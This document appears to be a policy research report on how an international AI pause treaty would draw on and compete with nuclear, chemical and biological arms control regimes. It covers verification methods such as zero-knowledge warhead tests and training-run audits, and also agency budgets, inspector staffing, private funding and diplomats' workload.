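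Interviews need the least equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification and presents interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple, with precedents to draw on. The paper expresses less certainty about how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie. They may still be the most useful method for biology. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from scientists who defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Safe reporting channels for AI researchers could be a model for biologists, though a dictatorship would probably interfere with both.

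Few of the more technical methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most would need years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for them. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least mature. One estimate cited in that review is that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A pause that began soon would therefore rely on inspectors, cameras and interviews, which the older regimes already use, and most of the new technology would reach those regimes later.

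### Confirming a fact without revealing the secret behind it

A better way to check objects whose design is secret is probably the most valuable thing an AI pause could contribute to arms control. American and Russian treaties have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count from outside. Deeper cuts would have to cover warheads in storage and on their way to dismantlement. Inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed drum contains a real warhead, but a measurement good enough to prove this would also reveal the warhead's design.

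The usual way to verify a warhead without revealing secret measurements is an information barrier, a computer that analyses the measurements and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host has reason to worry that the computer leaks secrets, and the inspector has reason to worry that the host has rigged it. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposed a test that never records the secret. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

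The method can be explained with marbles. Alice has two bags with equal numbers of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they are equal without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets in each of those pairs match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held equal numbers, but Bob cannot work out what that number was because he never knew how many marbles were already in the buckets.

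The version for warheads uses bubbles that neutrons create in a gel instead of marbles. It compares each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one the inspector picked from a deployed missile.

1. The host prepares a set of detectors for each object, alone, and preloads them with bubbles. The preload is the complement of the reference warhead's image, so a detector that will sit behind a dense part starts with more bubbles.
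2. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the reference.
3. A neutron beam passes through each object into its detectors, while both sides check the strength of the beam.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows the total that the beam would have produced with nothing in the way.

Suppose that total is 1,200 (close to the total in a later experiment; the other numbers here are invented). At one position the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles, so the host preloads 700. At another it lets through enough for 300, so the host preloads 900. The inspector sees about 1,200 in both places and learns nothing about the shape inside. If someone has removed material and the first position receives 550 instead of 500, the total rises to 1,250. Counts of this size vary by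 about 35 by chance, so the difference is not convincing. With ten times the exposure, the excess would be 500 and the random variation only about 110, so the inspector could be confident that something was wrong.

The inspector assigns the detectors at random because a host could try to cheat by preparing false preloads that match false warheads. Suppose the host presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, with nine false preloads and one true one. The true preload has a 1 in 10 chance of being paired with the reference, in which case everything appears to match. Otherwise, at least one object is paired with the wrong preload. If such a mismatch goes undetected 10% of the time, the host's total chance of avoiding detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Three independent rounds would reduce it to less than 1%.

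That 19% comes from Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, who also built the first working demonstration. They used patterns of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads, with seven bubble detectors. When the pattern matched the reference, the counts varied around the expected total as chance would predict. Reversing the pattern, or adding or removing one steel cube, produced a clear difference. Swapping a steel cube for an aluminium one was harder to detect, and they suggest repeating the test in such cases.

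The principle works on simple objects, at one angle and one neutron energy. It also depends on two conditions that more engineering may not remove. The inspector needs a genuine reference warhead, because a fake would pass if it were compared with a matching fake. The host also has to prepare the preloads honestly, since a mismatch can reveal something about the object. Philippe and colleagues see this risk as a possible deterrent to cheating, but a government might worry that an innocent mistake would expose its design.

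### Checking a training run, and what could travel back

An AI company would face much the same problem as the owner of a warhead. It would have to show that it had trained only what the treaty allows while protecting its model weights and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory and that the company keep a record of how it trained the model. An inspector could later repeat a short piece of the training and check that it leads from one snapshot to the next. Monitoring the chip supply chain would make it hard to train a second model on unregistered chips.

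Somebody has to run the repeated piece on a computer that both sides trust, which brings back the problem with information barriers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device at the edge of the data centre that would record a hash of all traffic in and out. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original data. If an inspector asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic.

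A zero-knowledge proof would reduce the need for trust further. The company publishes a commitment, which binds it to a particular set of weights without revealing them, and then generates a proof that those weights have some property. With the method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor can check a claim about a trained model without repeating the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took about two minutes, and checking it took less than half a second. But the proof covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show what else the company trained.

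Proving each step of the training takes far more computing time. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a full 60-day training run would take more than 160 years on the same hardware. Unless the methods improved a great deal, inspectors would have to settle for proofs of a sample of the steps.

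Little of this mathematics would help directly with warheads. It works on numbers already in a computer, but someone has to measure a warhead first, and even a perfect proof would be worthless if the readings were false. Three other results of the AI work look more useful.

Trusted hardware could matter most. Baker and colleagues list the problems that AI verification still has to solve, including how to scan a chip to confirm that it matches its published design, and how to build enclosures and small computing clusters that two rivals can secure together. If the United States and China funded such equipment and came to trust it, arms control inspectors could use it inside information barriers and avoid some of the difficulty that has held those barriers back.

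Hashes could also protect declarations. A government might publish a hash of each warhead's record without revealing where any warhead is. Inspectors would choose a few records, and the government would disclose only those. It could not alter them after the choice without detection, because they would no longer match the published hashes. The procedure requires no new physics, and using it for a chip register would test it on millions of items.

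Kimpson's sensor and the bubble test also share a weakness. Both compare an unknown object with a reference that the inspector believes is genuine, and both fail if it is not. Kimpson suggests that the inspector test the system by giving it something known to be forbidden and seeing whether the alarm goes off. A warhead inspector could do the same with a known fake, though this would not reveal every kind of faulty reference.

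None of these gains strictly requires a treaty. The idea of using cryptography in warhead verification came from a conversation between a computer scientist and two physicists, and *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the fuller account of that idea, already suggested using it for personal and confidential data. A pause would add money and urgency, but it would not make a government willing to open its warhead stores. Panda and McKeon still advise doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely.

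### Why biology gains least

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements to limit a technology are hardest to reach when outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones and it is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and seeing more exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is used everywhere.

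Peaceful and military work in biology can share equipment, staff and even the strain. AI chips can likewise do both permitted and forbidden work, but a large training run needs scarce equipment and a lot of power, while growing a dangerous culture needs neither. A bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies about a millionfold in ten hours, so even a complete count of vials in the morning may tell an inspector little about how much exists by evening. Fujimoto and Benz add that biological research involves many private firms as well as governments, and that the necessary skills have spread around the world.

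Iraq is a partial exception. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors compared Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, with what its hospitals and laboratories could have used. Several tonnes were unaccounted for, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. A chip register would involve the same kind of accounting. But the inspectors had powers the Security Council imposed on a defeated country, and Iraq had bought the material in very large amounts from foreign suppliers.

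DNA synthesis may be the closest biological equivalent to the chip supply chain, because fewer companies make synthetic DNA than use it. Screening services could use cryptographic methods from AI verification to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the customer's design or publishing the list. This would help biosecurity governance even if it didn't help inspectors judge a laboratory's intentions.

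### The chemical model and the BWC protocol

Governments have already tried to adapt the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The chemical treaty, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and inspectors visit those plants. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, under managed access.

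The negotiators of a BWC protocol adapted much of this in their work from 1995. Their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a text of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001. Under it, states would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities, a new organisation would have visited declared sites, and a member that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation.

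In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with further changes. The United States objected that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a government would not declare a secret programme and a visit to a declared laboratory could not establish what its owners intended. It also objected that visits would put secrets at risk in biodefence and in the pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries.

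Supporters replied that no one had expected certainty. Declarations and visits would make cheating harder and give intelligence agencies something to check their own information against. They argued that managed access would protect secrets, as it did in chemical plants that American companies had already agreed to open. Some also complained that Washington had rejected the text as too weak after its own negotiators pressed for limits on visits. That September, the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, and critics took this as a sign that protecting those projects had mattered more than the government admitted.

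The objection that inspections would not detect cheating was strong for routine visits. The chemical system works partly because a militarily useful stock of nerve agent usually runs to tonnes, and there is no equivalent threshold for bacteria, which can be kept in a few vials. The objection was weaker for investigations of a specific suspicion, where inspectors could have followed up an outbreak, a defector's account or unusual purchases. The objection about secrets could not have been decisive by itself, since the United States had accepted similar risks in its chemical industry. A successful AI pause could further weaken the objection about secrets, but would do almost nothing to answer the one about detection.

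### Better detection exposes more

The two American objections are connected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but not so much that an enemy learns how to attack that state. Often no level of inspection satisfies both conditions. They find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War.

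*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the argument to AI and adds that better technology can make the problem worse. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and science could not settle how much doubt each government should accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

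Daley expects AI to make such disputes self-reinforcing. Better analysis would reveal more violations, but also more unrelated secrets, from the same data. Records of power use meant to rule out forbidden training, for example, might reveal how efficiently a company uses its chips. The host would then restrict the data, leaving more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more access.

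Better image-analysis software could harm the older regimes even if their inspection rules stayed the same. A government that agreed years ago to a camera in a nuclear plant accepted what an analyst could learn by looking at the pictures. If analysts can now learn much more by using software, the government may ask for fewer cameras or a longer delay before anyone sees the images.

Zero-knowledge methods partly protect sensitive information. If every bubble detector shows the same total, there is no hidden picture for even a far better algorithm to recover. Satellite images and interviews lack this protection. The historical record is also more encouraging than the theory, since Scher and colleagues note that the first START treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Daley describes a limited arrangement in which both countries keep developing AI, whereas a firm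 pause might make some commercial secrets less sensitive. It would probably make others more sensitive, because an algorithm that gave one side a quick start after the pause would be very valuable.

### AI as a verification tool

AI can also do some of the inspecting. Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, trained a neural network to judge whether two simulated objects were the same from the radiation they gave off under a beam. The method can distinguish isotopes, which they consider the neutron test weak at doing. To protect the design, they ran a smaller version of the network on encrypted data, so its operator would never see the measurements. This version was right 93.4% of the time. That is promising for a simulation but too low for a treaty with thousands of warheads. If the network misjudged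 genuine warheads at a similar rate, inspectors would raise more than 60 false alarms for every thousand. The protocol also needs an independent authority to own the algorithm, and the nuclear powers would have to agree on one.

The most prominent proposal came in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and would pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The offer was striking because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol. Trump did not explain in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it, or what would happen after it raised an alarm.

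A year later, the work in Geneva was still at an early stage. In *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, Lopez Conte (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament research institute had convened discussions on how science could strengthen the convention, from expert advice to practical tools. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) doubts that AI and biological weapons are a promising subject for diplomacy at all, and calls proposals for an international agreement against AI-designed biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Lewis is criticizing limits on AI, not the use of AI in inspections, but both would depend on the same governments.

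Software could still help by comparing a country's yearly BWC report with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and disease outbreaks, and flagging discrepancies. But many members never send reports, and the BWC has no inspectors to investigate what the software flags.

A pause would probably permit such tools. The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models and train new ones using up to 10^22 operations without permission. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion fragments of text, and the warhead network is tiny by comparison. People could also adapt a larger existing model, within the draft's separate limit on further training. The older regimes would lose any better analysis that future models might have offered, and a verification project that needed a new training method could violate the ban on research.

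Getting governments to trust a shared model may be harder than finding the computing power to run it. They would want to examine the model before it is used to assess their compliance, and perhaps to run their own copies. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends limiting the spread of models that could automate AI research, which may include the most capable general systems. A small model that compares radiation readings could be shared with every government without much risk. Assessing a biological laboratory's intentions probably requires a much more general model, so the restrictions would most affect the kind of tool needed for the BWC.

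## Inspectors, agencies and money

An AI pause would need people to install whatever monitoring equipment it relied on, visit sites and argue about the readings. Many of the people with experience of this work at a few national laboratories or at the two international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. Both agencies ran short of cash in 2026.

### What the older agencies have to spend

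The IAEA's roughly 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026). The agency's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The secretariat had proposed a budget that would keep up with inflation, but member states froze spending at the 2025 level, cutting the plan by 3.8% a year. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) also lists €159.4 million of operational work for 2026 that the regular budget does not cover. That work goes ahead only if individual governments volunteer the money, which Carlson and Tilemann warn can give donors too much influence over what the agency does.

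Late payments turned the IAEA's tight budget into a crisis. The United States and China together owe 45% of that budget, roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the agency's head told its governing board that it could cover operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not paid by then, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so a large contributor can seriously disrupt the agency's work without penalty.

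The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical inspections, is much smaller. Its 2026 budget provides €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and allows for 210 inspections of industrial sites (OPCW, 2025). By late November a quarter of the money was missing, largely because the United States had not paid in full (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The OPCW's new head told staff that operations would pause in December, and the agency may have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria. The United States has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to Koblentz (2026) in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Yet the State Department had itself said that the two verification agencies affected by Washington's reported funding limits advance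 American security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*).

The BWC's members fully fund its four-person support unit, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). In March 2017 the unit had only enough money to extend its staff's contracts until the end of April, and The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) describes how the Russian, British and American ambassadors jointly asked other members to pay what they owed. A reserve fund set up in 2018 eased the problem but did not solve it, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on BWC meetings.

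The United Nations, whose disarmament office houses the unit, is also short of money. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, 7% less than the year before, and IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that it abolishes 2,900 posts. In July the UN's finance chief said it had no cash beyond August. The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026) reported that the United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years and China owed about $430 million for 2026. The General Assembly had just changed the UN's financial rules, a change that the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* describes as temporary help with the shortage.

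The shortages reflect governments' spending choices and were not caused by AI. A quarter of the OPCW's budget is about €21 million, a small sum for the governments concerned. A pause treaty would therefore not automatically take money from the older agencies. But they have almost no spare staff or money, so even a small loss of either would hurt them.

### Three ways to staff a pause

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines who usually inspects whom, using a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University in Sweden. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The analysis sorts these mechanisms by whether the parties inspect each other, the treaty creates a new organisation, or an existing organisation provides the inspectors. It came out of a two-day event in April 2026 attended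 by about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students.

In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms had the parties inspect each other and 4.9% used an organisation's inspectors. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% used an organisation's inspectors, about ten times the two-party share. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest this is because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They see a strong precedent for an international AI inspectorate, which seems slightly generous, since more than half the multilateral mechanisms didn't use an organisation's inspectors. The percentages are also based on small numbers. They would fit 58 of 61 two-party mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, for a total of 99.

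A pause could follow either pattern, since the MIRI draft would start with two countries in charge but is meant for many.

Organisations also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate that states did when inspecting each other. The IAEA uses cameras and seals, and the test ban organisation in Vienna has a network of 337 facilities. This may be partly because a permanent body can maintain equipment for decades, while many two-party treaties only required counting missiles. If an AI treaty followed the same pattern, an international agency would need relatively few travelling inspectors and many technicians and analysts, the kind of staff who keep the IAEA's own monitoring equipment working.

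Giving the job to the IAEA would avoid some duplication, because it already has lawyers, laboratories and a system for protecting confidential information. The political argument is that Washington and Beijing would have a stronger reason to pay their dues on time if they needed the agency for the pause, and those dues would also support its nuclear inspectors.

IAEA members have frozen the agency's budget. Dividing its verification budget by the number of inspectors gives about €214,000 each, including equipment and support. At that rate, 200 AI inspectors would cost about €43 million, a quarter of what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification. Carlson and Tilemann recall that members restricted the budget while the agency was taking on demanding inspections in Iraq and Iran, and it came to rely more on voluntary contributions. Governments could fund AI inspections in the same way and earmark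 all of the money, which would leave nothing extra for nuclear inspections. The IAEA's statute covers atomic energy, so members would probably have to amend it to allow AI inspections. In 1999 they approved an amendment to enlarge the governing board, but a quarter of a century later too few of them had ratified it for it to take effect.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving the IAEA extra AI duties. They propose a new organisation that would draw on the OPCW's experience with private industry and rely on sensors, as the test ban organisation does. Its staff would monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and visit sites when something looked wrong. Unusual readings could trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

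A separate agency would leave the IAEA's mandate unchanged but would have to find staff. The technical body in the MIRI draft would need chip specialists, who have no close equivalent in the older agencies. It would also need people who can maintain seals, read satellite images and negotiate access to a secret site, and the IAEA employs many of those. If the new agency opened in Vienna, they could switch jobs without relocating. If it hired 80 of the IAEA's 800 inspectors, the other 720 would each have to do about 4.2 field checks a year instead of 3.75, an 11% increase, until the IAEA had trained replacements.

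The OPCW might lose less to an AI agency because it already limits most staff to seven years. It has about 100 inspectors, so around 14 must leave in an average year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for a brain drain. An AI agency could hire inspectors as they left, without weakening chemical inspections, and so keep their experience within the wider profession.

National governments would supply the inspectors for mutual inspection. Under the 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Watching 20 Chinese data centres in the same way would take 600 Americans at a time, and China would need a similar number in the United States. Many of the Americans would come from defence agencies, intelligence services and weapons laboratories, which would also have to supply inspectors for any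 new treaty with Russia. These organisations currently have no nuclear arms inspections to carry out in Russia, so an AI pause might preserve inspection skills that would otherwise be lost as people retire.

The entries on losses and gains in this table rest on reasoning, since nobody has tried any of the three arrangements for AI.

| | IAEA takes on the task | Separate agency | States inspect each other |
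|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Existing IAEA staff and new AI specialists | Recruits from older agencies, laboratories and AI companies | Officials from defence, intelligence and laboratories |
| Who pays | All IAEA members, or volunteers | The pause's members, at first the United States and China | Each government, probably from its security budget |
| Main loss to older bodies | Money and managers' attention | Experienced technicians and inspectors | Experts on arms control between states |
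| Main gain | Shared facilities and perhaps prompter payment | New methods and jobs for people leaving the OPCW | Inspection skills kept in use |
| Effect on the BWC | Small | Small, unless the agency also covers biological AI models | Small |

A separate agency with its own income looks safest for the nuclear regime, provided it agrees with the IAEA on how many people it may recruit each year. Mutual inspection would protect the IAEA even better, but it would put the greatest strain on the small national teams if Washington and Moscow returned to negotiations.

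### Would an AI agency outbid the others?

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They say the gap would make it hard for the AI agency to hire and keep engineers. It might also protect the older agencies or endanger them, depending on how the new one set its pay.

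Nuclear inspectors can't normally take a job designing language models, so the AI industry's salaries don't tempt them much. The AI agency couldn't offer them much of a raise either if it paid everyone on the usual international scale or made an exception only for engineers. A single high scale for all staff would be dangerous because it could draw inspectors away from the IAEA. If the agency offered $200,000 to any experienced inspector, the IAEA would have to raise the pay of its 800 inspectors from about $105,000, the middle of the present range, to match that. This would cost $76 million a year, more than a third of its verification budget.

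The IAEA could lose staff to an AI agency even if both paid the same, because job security and benefits matter too. It has been cutting the cost of staff benefits, and the EU has said it hopes that new limits on health insurance for retired staff will not make recruitment and retention harder. The IAEA also recently came close to running out of cash, so an agency that the United States and China regarded as urgent would be an attractive employer for IAEA staff.

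A pause might narrow the pay gap between AI companies and inspectorates. AI salaries are high partly because companies are racing to build better models. If a treaty stopped the race, the top companies would need fewer of their roughly 5,000 technical staff for frontier work, and some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* might want to become inspectors. But the companies would still run and sell existing models, so pay would probably not fall to IAEA levels.

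Even without a treaty, some specialists have started to work on AI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) describes a meeting on AI and nuclear weapons for which two nuclear specialists, Ankit Panda and Austin Long, wrote the background papers. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, worked with Anthropic on software to detect dangerous nuclear questions. That November, President Trump directed the Energy Department's laboratories, including those that design warheads, to work on a large AI research programme called the Genesis Mission. SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, tests how well AI models can help with laboratory work on viruses.

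These examples show that AI takes up specialists' time, but not how many people have changed fields or whether their old work suffered. Some of the work serves both fields. Participants at the FAS meeting, for instance, discussed how to reduce the risks of using AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. A fair test would compare a pause with a continued AI boom, which also draws on these specialists. A treaty would add demand for inspectors but might reduce the laboratories' demand for experts to build and test new models.

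Panda and McKeon suggest a cheaper way to share knowledge, which they call an expert verification exchange. They argue that AI researchers are doing badly needed technical work on verification, but that even excellent work may fail when somebody has to turn it into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution. They think nuclear experience can help with that step, and want AI researchers and nuclear experts to talk to each other more. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a rough precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which let them try out their methods together before their governments had agreed on the final rules for verification.

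An exchange would take less staff time from the older regimes than recruitment would, because the experts would keep their jobs. If 40 nuclear specialists each spent a tenth of their time on it, their employers would lose the equivalent of four full-time staff. Nuclear governance would gain little unless the AI engineers also worked on nuclear problems, such as building an information barrier that both sides could trust. Biologists could take part too, but they would have to come from universities and health agencies, since the BWC's support unit is too small to spare anyone.

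### Whose budget would pay

The United States and China would initially fund the agency proposed in the MIRI draft. They are also the two largest contributors to the IAEA and the UN, and have been paying both late. The State Department pays US dues to the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW from one account for international organisations. The AI agency would compete directly with these bodies for money if its dues came from that account and Congress did not enlarge it, but much less if they came from the defence budget.

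Supporters of AI verification often want to fund it from sources other than disarmament budgets. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton urges the British government to back the technology as a source of economic growth and diplomatic influence. Disarmament agencies would be unlikely to receive money from an industry or science budget anyway, so they would lose nothing. AI companies could also contribute. A yearly fee of $25 on each of the 20.2 million frontier chips counted by Epoch AI would raise about $500 million, roughly the size of the IAEA's regular budget. Disarmament agencies would benefit only if governments agreed to share the fee with them.

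The BWC is probably the most exposed to competition for public money, because its members are deciding whether to build anything larger. A working group has been drafting proposals that include a fund for international cooperation and a system for reviewing new science. CBW Events reported that in December 2025 many delegations were already struggling to win approval at home for higher contributions. By August 2026, negotiators had settled or nearly settled 93.5% of the text, and their last scheduled session was due to begin on 7 December. If they fail, many members will not want to commit resources for another four years to a process that might produce nothing, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

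That reluctance has causes other than AI, but finance ministries could use an expensive AI treaty as another reason for it. The timing would be especially bad for the BWC if pause negotiations began just as its members were deciding whether to fund new institutions. Individual governments might still support projects they like. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa* (2026), for example, records a promise of 4.5 million Canadian dollars between 2026 and 2029 to help countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region join and implement the convention. The money, about 1.5 million a year, pays for outreach, training and legal help, but does not give the support unit a permanent income.

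### Private donors

Private donors rarely pay for inspectors. They mostly fund the think tanks and university programmes where many arms control experts train and where governments later look for advisers. There are exceptions. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million towards an IAEA reserve of reactor fuel on condition that governments contributed twice as much, which they did.

The MacArthur Foundation was for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field, and it made its last grants in 2023. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises wealthy donors, estimated that philanthropists had been spending about $47 million a year on nuclear security and that MacArthur's exit would cut this to roughly $30 million. MacArthur decided to leave after an outside evaluation found little prospect of reaching its main goal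 of limiting the materials countries can use to make bombs. It announced this before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the exit is poor evidence that AI takes money from nuclear work.

MacArthur later became a major AI donor. In October 2025 it helped launch Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI and its effects on society. That averages $100 million a year, more than twice what all private donors had been spending on nuclear security. AI has probably made MacArthur less likely to return to the nuclear field, though it may not be why the foundation left.

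Other donors filled part of the gap. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, which also direct money to AI safety, both opened funds that support nuclear work. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on large AI training runs, has paid for research on how a nuclear war would affect the climate and food supply. Biosecurity has benefited more than nuclear work. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), one of the largest funders of AI safety, has supported biosecurity for about a decade and gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2017. People who worry about AI as a threat to human survival often worry about engineered pandemics too, so they are unusually willing to fund work on both.

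The drawback is that all three fields now depend on some of the same donors. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported both AI safety and biosecurity. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, groups in both fields lost grants they had been counting on.

Economists have studied whether a new appeal takes money from existing causes. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) followed British donors through major disaster appeals, using records from accounts dedicated to charitable giving. The appeals raised total giving, and donors changed the timing of their gifts to other charities but did not give them less overall. Deryugina and Marx (2021) found a similar result in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, using American tax data on giving after deadly tornadoes. Donations rose in places far from the storms, and charities there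 did not lose donations. The estimates were uncertain enough to allow for some substitution, but no more than about 16 cents lost elsewhere for each new dollar.

Both results suggest that donors don't have a fixed amount to give. But they come from large numbers of people responding to sudden disasters, while nuclear policy groups depend on a few institutions that plan years ahead. An American foundation normally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, and many treat that figure as a target. One with $8 billion would give away $400 million. To fund a new $50 million AI programme, its board could raise the payout to about 5.6%, but many boards would take the money from existing programmes instead. The research is therefore a better guide to new donors, including people who have made fortunes from AI, than to established foundations.

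Delayed funding can also harm a small organisation more than it would the charities in these studies, as the BWC's cash shortage in 2017 suggests. If a donor postpones a gift by six months, the yearly total may be the same, but a research group with no reserves may already have laid off its specialists.

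## Negotiators' time and public attention

A government with money can hire more inspectors quickly, but negotiators need years to gain experience, and conference days are limited. An AI pause would therefore compete with the older treaties for diplomats' time even if it had its own budget.

### Who does the work

A large foreign ministry has an arms control department at home and a disarmament ambassador with a team in Geneva, while a small country may have one diplomat there who covers disarmament along with human rights or trade. Larger countries also use the same people in several forums. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair of the BWC Working Group, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, is also Brazil's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body. A participant list from the Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat (2026) shows that Australia's ambassador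 to the conference also led its delegation to the treaty's 2026 meeting, which dealt with conventional weapons.

These diplomats also change posts every few years, so missions must regularly train new ones. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs a yearly course for diplomats newly arrived in Geneva. UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course* (2025) reports that 244 people from more than 100 countries took it between 2019 and 2025, or about 35 a year. Disarmament also competes with the UN's other work in the city. UN Geneva's *2023 in Numbers* reports 8,478 meetings that year, including 1,614 held elsewhere, which leaves about 27 in Geneva per working day.

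The best attendance figures come from *Patterns of participation in multilateral disarmament forums* (Hugo and Egeland, 2020), which is based on the participant lists of 24 meetings held between 2015 and 2018. Countries with economies above $500 billion registered for 95% of the meetings of treaties and bodies they belonged to, compared with 29% for countries with economies below $5 billion. The largest economies also sent delegations more than three times the size of those from the smallest. Russia averaged nearly 25 people and the United States 17, while twelve countries averaged fewer than two. At the BWC's 2018 meeting, the average delegation had just over four people.

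*Patterns in participation* (Minor, 2016), an earlier study of thirteen forums, found that poorer countries also speak less often and hold fewer formal positions when they do attend. They are less likely to submit the reports that treaties require.

Small delegations have the most trouble when a conference splits into groups. CBW Events reports that delegates at the August 2026 BWC talks spent much of the week in informal small groups. This helped them find compromises, particularly on a proposed system for reviewing new science. But a one-person delegation can follow only one group at a time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that many BWC delegations are short of people and money and cannot take part on equal terms.

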